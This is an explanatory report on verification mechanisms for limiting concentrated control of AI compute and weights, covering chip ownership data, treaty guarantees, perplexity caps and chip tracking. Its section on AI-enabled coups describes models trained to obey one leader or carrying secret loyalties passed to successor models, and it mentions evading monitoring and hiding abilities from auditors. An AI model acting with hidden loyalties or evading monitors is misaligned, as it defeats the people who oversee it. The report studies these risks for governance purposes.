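# Verification mechanisms for limiting the concentration of AI compute and model weights

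## What would be limited, and how concentrated is it now?

Verification mechanisms for limiting the concentration of AI check whether a state, a company or a small group is keeping within agreed limits on the AI it controls. The limits could apply to computing power, to trained models, or to decisions to train and release them. Researchers have published designs for records that nobody can alter unnoticed, chips that report on their own work, and locks that several parties must open together. They developed most of these designs for safety treaties between states or for export controls, and some suit limiting concentration better than others. For example, a rule that stops a rival state from buying chips may not restrict a chief executive who already has them.

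### Compute, weights and decisions

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It can be counted in chips or in operations. The chips are AI accelerators ("AI chips"), processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. The operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic step on a decimal number, and developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. American AI companies cannot get enough chips, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

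Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weights are much harder to track than chips because they are stored as a file. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and a developer who publishes them cannot take them back. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

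Decisions about whether to start a training run, how many chips it gets, and who may use the result can also be concentrated. Our World in Data notes that the seven largest training runs on record all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so very few companies have made the biggest of these decisions. However, the record is incomplete. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, and a company may be missing from the top seven only because it publishes less.

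AI compute and model weights can be concentrated in one country, in one company, or among a few people inside a company or government, and reducing concentration at one level can increase it at another. For example, if a state that has fallen behind a rival merges its AI companies into a single national project, the gap between the two states may narrow, but one director would then control what several competing boards used to.

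### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip stocks from company accounts, analysts' figures and data-centre records. To add up different chips, it converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, so the totals are approximate even where the chip counts are accurate.

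Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost four million of those came from TPUs, which Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the leading American owners.

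The ownership series stops before the first quarter of 2026, because Epoch AI left that quarter out while the data were still provisional. This gap matters more than it would for land or oil, because the supply of compute is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *AI chips* gives a newer estimate, that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth has continued at a similar pace, more than half of the compute in the world today was added after the series ends.

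Of all the compute acquired since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) also uses Epoch's data and puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. The 72% figure covers compute located in the United States, whoever owns it, so its closeness to the 71% that five companies own worldwide is a coincidence.

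Estimates of China's share depend heavily on the counting method. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. That would put the Chinese total near two million, about a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. This matches the 10% estimate from customs and production data, but the smuggling range is so wide that the match could be coincidence. China's share rises to about 18% when measured in chips instead of computing power, as 何 reports, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. A treaty that capped national shares would have to specify how to measure them.

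The supply of AI chips is also concentrated, and Nvidia's share is larger than any single owner's share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute and that Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. This concentration makes checks built into hardware conceivable, since a few designers could put them into most new chips.

### Who uses them

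OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures because they rent compute, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits to the cloud company that provides it. In September 2026 Epoch therefore published separate estimates of compute use, covering research, training and running finished models. The table shows the December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and each developer's main source of chips.

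| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company, with some rented |
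| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock in operation at the time at roughly 16 million, so the five would have a little under 40% of it. Use was therefore less concentrated than ownership. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

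The company that owns compute can be different from the one that uses it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. A cap on ownership would count those chips against xAI, even though Anthropic decides what to run on them. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute might add a quarter to OpenAI's total, and notes that OpenAI earns revenue from it without operating it. A limit on OpenAI's compute would have to specify whether such cases count.

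Use may not stay less concentrated for long. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year against threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres, which would make it an owner of compute as well as a user. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would then reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last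 without an upheaval in the wider economy.

All of these figures are company-level and don't show how many people inside each company can command the chips.

### The case for worry

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, locates much of the danger in that gap. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. AI that does their jobs would remove this constraint if its makers trained it to obey one leader, which the paper calls singular loyalty. This could happen without a plot, as in the paper's scenario where an army under pressure buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which to obey when the two conflict.

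A model could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a model could pass its secret loyalty on to later models, which might end up in the armed forces. The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI help than anyone else with weapons design, hacking and political strategy. This danger doesn't require any AI in the army or the civil service.

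Limits on compute and weights bear mostly on exclusive access. Counting chips reveals nothing about whom a model obeys.

Compute matters to the argument because it determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 will have 100 million H100-equivalents. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP per second. Published estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. This range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain, so the calculation supports little more than the conclusion that the workforce would be very large. It also assumes the company has twenty times the compute that Google owned at the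 end of 2025.

The number of leading projects is expected to shrink because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the others. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. Inside a project, managers would keep dangerous capabilities from the public and from most staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Automation would then replace the researchers who need access today and who might have objected.

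Davidson and colleagues also list trends that reduce concentration. In their data, more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leaders with comparatively little compute, and theft may spread model weights further. Davidson and colleagues judge that these forces are weaker overall, but they did not calculate this.

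Their case rests on reasoning about incentives and on hypothetical scenarios, because there has been no AI-enabled coup to study. In April 2025 they wrote that all the dangers required AI far more capable than any then available. AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, so part of that condition is now closer to being met. Competition between companies would help, but they argue it would not be enough, because an executive or a senior official could misuse a leading position even with several equally strong rivals.

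### Sharing access, and the danger of sharing too widely

Davidson and colleagues propose enabling several parties to notice and object. Developers would tell the executive branch and lawmakers from all major parties what their models can do and who is using how much compute. Contracts between companies and governments would let either side veto especially dangerous projects, which Davidson and colleagues consider both useful and practical. They would avoid a single national project unless other risks made it necessary, and would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, which is how Google got most of its compute.

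In their view, how widely a capability should be shared depends on what it does. Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but access to it should not be widened. Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors should have access to the models that do AI research, so that nobody acting alone can use those models to plant a secret loyalty. Strategic advice should normally be open to everyone.

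The obvious way to prevent exclusive access to a model is to publish its weights, but criminals can then download them too. In a recent test by Epoch's researchers, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The result shows that a serious attack no longer requires access to a restricted model. However, the test took place offline and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, so it does not prove that every browser is vulnerable.

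Davidson and colleagues accept this objection for dangerous capabilities. They want those capabilities shared among trusted parties, under monitoring, and consider access by one actor alone the main outcome to avoid. In their view, withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the model's safeguards, because a person who did would become its sole user. They name kinds of holder, such as auditors and opposition parties, but don't say how many there should be. It remains unclear how many holders are enough to restrain one another but still few enough to keep weights from leaking.

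### Checking a limit and enforcing it

Verification means giving one party, the verifier, evidence that another, the prover, is keeping to a rule. Enforcement means making a breach impossible or stopping it. A speed camera is a form of verification, since a driver can still speed past it and be fined later. A governor on a lorry's engine is a form of enforcement because it prevents the lorry from going above a set speed.

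Anthropic's plan of September 2026 is a form of monitoring. The company published figures on how it allocates compute, among other things, and said it would embed outside evaluators to monitor them. The evaluators could report a figure that concerned them, but nothing in the arrangement would stop a training run. Monitoring of this kind works when someone is able and willing to act on the findings in time. It may not be enough against a leader determined to seize power, and Davidson and colleagues concede that such a leader could remove many safeguards. They expect technically enforced terms of service to last longer, because no single party can remove them. But someone has to control the enforcement, and that control also gives them power.

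Both kinds of mechanism use a few ideas from cryptography and hardware security. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. Software publishers often print a hash beside a download so that users can check that their copy is intact. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing a model's weights straight after training, keeping the hash in several safe places and regularly comparing it with a new hash of the weights. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since the first hash, but not that the model was sound at that point.

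A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Phones check the signature on a software update to confirm that it came from the manufacturer, and reject forgeries. In attestation, a device signs a statement about what it is, where it is or what it is running. Some banking apps require such a statement and won't run if the phone reports altered system software. An AI chip could in principle sign a similar statement about its location or workload.

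A signed statement is only as reliable as whatever signs it. The root of trust is the component that people must trust because every other check depends on it. A border officer, for example, relies on the office that issues passports, and if that office sells blank ones, careful inspection at the border will not help. For an AI chip, the root of trust is usually a secret key and a small circuit that the manufacturer put there, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer too.

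k-of-n approval is a rule that any k out of n key holders must agree before something happens. A charity whose bank releases money on the signatures of any two of its three trustees has a 2-of-3 rule. The same rule could govern who runs a model without safeguards, and Davidson and colleagues mention multi-party permission for exactly that. The choice of k settles two things at once, because any k holders can act and any n − k + 1 can block. With five holders and k set at four, it takes four to start a training run and only two to prevent one. The arithmetic also assumes that the holders are independent: if one person can dismiss three of the five, that person can block every run, and needs to win over only one more holder to start one.

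## Which limits on concentration could be agreed and checked?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists seven "balance of power guarantees", which are ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others in AI. Several depend on the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-protected processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. Others require little more than counting chips or drones.

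They are worried about a feedback loop. AI already speeds up AI research, so a state with a modest lead could use it to build better systems sooner, until the others could not catch up. Rivals who see this coming have a reason to race carelessly, or to attack while they still can. Aarne and Petrie therefore want to limit concentration between states mainly to prevent a war. They did not write the list with companies or chief executives in mind, although Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many treaty checks would also work for domestic regulation.

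### Caps on training inputs and on chips

The simplest guarantee caps the model size, data set size or total FLOP of a training run. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible, assuming the chips carry flexHEGs that rival states trust. But Scher and Thiergart, who also look at methods that need no new hardware, conclude that the limit would be difficult to verify against a well-funded state that wants to cheat. In their scheme, inspectors would find the AI chips, rule out sites too small for a large run, and check that the remaining sites have too few unexplained chip-hours to hide one. However, several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres as well.

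Even an exact count of FLOP would not account for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same inputs. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far fewer. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed those models but blocked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, if the outside estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is right.

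A cap's effect also depends on which stages of training and use it covers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it practises tasks such as coding and receives feedback on the results. Once trained, a "reasoning" model uses more compute to work through each problem before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws relied on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to reasoning. Later results support the warning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A cap on total training FLOP would cover reinforcement learning, but not the compute that a model uses to answer.

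Under a training cap, a state with more chips than its rivals could use the spare ones to run AI systems as researchers, whose discoveries would help it get more out of each permitted training run. A cap on all data-centre compute would slow this down, and Aarne and Petrie think that tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to verify such a cap, without flexHEGs. Agreeing on the number would be harder, because the United States has so much more compute than China that an equal cap would bind the Americans long before the Chinese.

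A cap on total compute would still leave an advantage to whoever has more efficient algorithms. It would also do little to prevent concentration inside a country, because a government could stay under its national total while giving every chip to one company.

### Caps on measured capability

A cap on what models can do deals with better algorithms more directly, since they would let a developer reach the cap sooner but not exceed it. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prevent a lead in capability more reliably than a cap on inputs. They also consider it technically difficult, because the tests would have to work even when the developer wants the model to look weak. Scher and Thiergart add that the verifier needs to know it is testing the right model, and that neither side's secrets should leak during the test.

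A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose the measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

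loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. If it always gave 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, so lower is better.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They argued that the limits had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and said that this put it at a real competitive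 disadvantage. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity can reveal progress that a count of chips would miss. OpenAI published perplexity scores for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

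Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, as 凤凰网科技 reports. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so the mismatch between loss and capability is unlikely to result from Anthropic's choice of tests for a rival's models.

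Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the two men differ mainly over how much this matters. Ivanov tried to measure this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A cap would also give companies more reason to improve reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less.

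Kaplan also objects that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure. They would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have a good reason to train its models differently. Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, though auditors would still be needed.

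The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights Anthropic's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

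Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that companies have made but cannot yet use. Someone could steal these discoveries, or a company could break the limit and use them all at once. The overhang matters more for concentration than for a simple slowdown, because the longer everyone else kept to the limit, the further ahead the first company to break it might get. They still support a perplexity limit judged by a reasonable third party, because they expect others to notice the worst gaming, after which the standard could be amended. They would also like the standard to restrict work on new algorithms.

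Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but outsiders would need access to unreleased models or internal records to measure them. Both sides of the argument work for companies that the limit would bind. They are also discussing a slowdown for everybody rather than a way to keep one actor from getting ahead. Aarne and Petrie point out that even if every country had equally capable models, a country with more chips or more efficient algorithms could deploy them more widely.

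### Shared access, vetoes and a joint project

States could require the leader to share its best models instead of holding it back. A flexHEG could be designed to run a newly trained model only after receiving confirmation that certain other parties had received a copy. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party to act like an escrow agent, who holds goods until both sides have met their terms. They think states would more likely use other kinds of pressure to make the leader share, possibly in return for a reasonable market price.

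The recipients would run the model privately on their own flexHEG chips. The sender could not withdraw it, and the recipients could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If this worked, it would make it easier to widen access without letting the weights leak. But the recipients would need to know that they had the leader's best model, since a developer might keep a stronger one for its own researchers. The leader would also keep the methods and staff that produced the model, so it could start on the next one with an advantage. A country with few chips might not be able to run many copies of the model.

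Mutual vetoes would give lagging states more influence. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that chips need to run at full speed. A narrower veto could apply only to new kinds of frontier training run, or to large expansions in the use of existing models. Aarne and Petrie consider this difficult to implement. States would need a way to recognise a new kind of run before it finished.

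They do not expect states to use a veto often. It is meant to give a lagging state something to bargain with when it asks the leader to slow down or share technology. They compare it to MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking dominance through AI. Withholding a licence would have a similar effect without an attack. The leader would keep what it already knows, though, and better algorithms might let it do more with any chips outside the scheme.

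A foreign veto over large training runs could limit concentration inside a country in a way that a national cap could not, because the head of a company or a national project would need the consent of other states, which have their own interests, before starting a run. This would constrain one person's power to build a stronger model, but it would not prevent that person from using an existing model against opponents at home.

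States could also put all frontier development into one international project. Members would not need special hardware to check on each other inside the project, but flexHEGs could help show that nobody was doing frontier work elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a significant political request that might develop gradually out of sharing or vetoes. A joint project would remove much of the advantage one member could gain over another by developing its own models. It would also place the most capable AI in a single organisation, so how the members divided control of it would matter a great deal.

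### Military caps and sovereignty guarantees

The last of the balance of power guarantees limits armed forces directly. States would agree to keep their military capabilities at roughly the current level and not, for example, build huge numbers of drones. Inspectors could check this fairly well without flexHEGs. The cap would protect the military balance as long as a country had to build new equipment to turn better AI into military strength. It would not cover an advantage in strategy, hacking or persuasion, and Aarne and Petrie do not know how to prevent a large civilian drone fleet from being quickly converted to military use. If one country's economy and technology moved far ahead, a cap on its current forces might no longer reassure other countries.

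All of these guarantees require the leading state to give up an advantage. Aarne and Petrie therefore describe an alternative, the sovereignty guarantee, in which a state may move ahead but promises not to use its lead to threaten others. For example, it could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. A treaty could restrict known technologies such as advanced missile defence, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did. Technologies that nobody has thought of yet are harder to restrict, because other countries would have to monitor a state's entire research system to verify that it was not developing them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could become less impossible if AI running on flexHEG chips eventually did most research, but they expect it to be intrusive and very challenging.

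The other version is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten other states, which would also protect countries without nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI has been verifiably trained to refuse offensive missions, and call the idea one of the most speculative in their report. The difference between offence and defence is also uncertain, because a country might describe a strike on missiles in enemy territory as defensive.

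Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the benefits of their progress while giving others less reason to attack. A lagging state would have to accept the leader's progress now in return for limits on the dangerous technologies foreseeable today. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state would be much weaker technologically and economically, and poorly placed to negotiate a new limit. Aarne and Petrie expect such states to press for a balance of power guarantee while they still have influence.

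A sovereignty guarantee therefore does little to prevent concentration, since it permits concentration and restricts only some of its uses. The idea may be more useful inside a country. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated army would in effect control the country. They suggest that hardware guarantees could help to keep such an army under democratic, civilian control, but do not elaborate.

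### Would states keep the agreement?

A state might join an agreement and then break it in secret to get ahead. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when this would be worthwhile. Two states, or two blocs, have agreed on restrictions, and each can cooperate or defect. Once one side detects a defection by the other, it defects as well and an unrestricted race begins. The model uses four quantities:

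- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If U(W) is 1.5, winning is worth one and a half times as much as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which has a value of 0. Losing the race also has a value of 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

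The first defector gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and that side wins it. Its expected value is therefore the value of winning multiplied by both probabilities, and cooperation is stable when this is less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom) as an example. The first two terms then multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning, has to stay below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%. If violations are detected immediately, the first defector has little head start and its chance of winning is close to 50%. That chance rises the longer it can hide the violation. Verification therefore supports the agreement by shortening the head start, even if it cannot physically prevent a violation.

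The table below applies the same inequality to other values. Each figure is the highest chance of winning the first defector can have before defection becomes attractive.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Stable at any chance |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 29% | 40% |

If the limit is below 50%, even immediate detection would not keep the agreement stable. The result therefore depends heavily on U(W), and a value as low as 1.5 favours stability. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state valuing extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. For a state mostly indifferent to gains beyond its existing position, U(W) would be near 1. They chose 1.5 as a balance between the two.

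A 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gives some support to the figure for P(doom). Their median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because the respondents had allowed for possible international coordination and had probably not counted smaller disasters, such as a war between great powers. In the model, however, the risk that matters is the one governments perceive.

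One of the thresholds printed in the appendix is wrong. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). The worst case for the agreement is a defector who is certain to win, so P(W|D) is 1 and the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Solving for P(doom) gives a different threshold:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Both expressions give 50% when U(W) is 2. At 1.5 the printed threshold is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the error makes cooperation look harder than it is. At 5 the printed threshold is 20% and the correct one is 80%, which would make a very fragile agreement look safe. Under the printed expression, a bigger prize takes less danger to deter, which is backwards. The error does not affect the 74% figure, which follows from the inequality. The main text also contains a smaller error, giving the assumption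 as U(W) of at least 1.5, where the appendix correctly has at most 1.5.

The same inequality applies to the decision to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join. With U(W) at 1.5, joining is worthwhile for that leader only if P(doom) is above about 17%, which is higher than their example assumes. If the leader's estimate is lower, the lagging side could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader.

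Even an agreement that satisfies the inequality can collapse if a rumour makes one side fear that the other will defect. Suppose the first defector has a 70% chance of winning, just inside the limit. Using the example values, defecting first is then worth 0.945, cooperation is worth 1, and being betrayed is worth 0.405. A state that saw even a 10% chance of betrayal would do better to defect first. If faster detection cut the first defector's chance of winning to 60%, the state would do better to cooperate unless it put the chance of betrayal above about 41%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

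Aarne and Petrie also use the model to compare agreements that rely on verification alone with agreements enforced by the chips themselves. Under verification alone, the victim of a violation can respond at once, which keeps the first defector's advantage small. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted, so Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable. But it would leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a breakdown could lead very quickly to a dangerous race.

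Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model makes several simplifications. A country would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, but the model gives both outcomes a value of 0. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the limit in their example would fall from 74% to about 68%. The model also treats any violation as complete defection, although a state might only refuse one inspection or carry out a little forbidden research. And a defector with a large lead might slow down to make the race safer, which would make defection more attractive than it is in the model. They expect their general conclusions to hold in a more realistic model.

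Some of the model's omissions matter more for concentration. It has only two players, so it leaves out any third country that could stay outside the agreement and overtake both. It also leaves out companies, although a handful of them own most of the world's AI compute. Most importantly, it assumes each state has a single set of preferences. A leader who expected to rule personally after winning might value victory far more than the country as a whole would. If that leader's U(W) were 5 and P(doom) were 10%, defection would be attractive at any chance of winning above 22%, however quickly the other side detected it.

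## How can outsiders tell how much compute an actor has?

A cap on compute works only if outsiders can count the chips, and owners near the limit have a reason to under-report them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written with treaties against catastrophic AI risks in mind, divides the job into three tasks. Inspectors must keep the chips they already monitor within the rules, track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and find existing undeclared chips. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty, any of which might stop a scheme sooner.

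A comparison of eight published proposals found that they focus mostly on chips already under monitoring, and concluded that this monitoring should be manageable. The chips sit together in known buildings, where inspectors can install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remain, someone can cut the power to the whole building. Such shutdowns would be less necessary if chips could report on their own work.

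### Following new chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could log each chip at the production line and follow it through testing and shipping to a data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production.

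Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. That could change if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work. Even then, they expect a secret factory to be easier to find than a secret data centre.

The supply chain is much less concentrated once chips leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, while others pass through a few large distributors, many small resellers, and server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Under American export rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. Tracking every chip to its final building would therefore require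 cooperation from many firms in many countries.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, an author of a 2026 report on chip tracking from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise says that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. Researchers have to model the rest, and nobody knows whether the known cases are half of the total or a tenth. The estimate counts chips, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's smuggling figures, which are in H100-equivalents.

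### Finding chips that nobody declared

If every new chip went into a monitored building, inspectors would only need to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Epoch AI's work shows how much such a search could find using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and located facilities holding 15%. These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, matching its share of the world's computing power in Epoch's figures.

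The 15% understates what a full search could find, since Epoch looked only for large facilities it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

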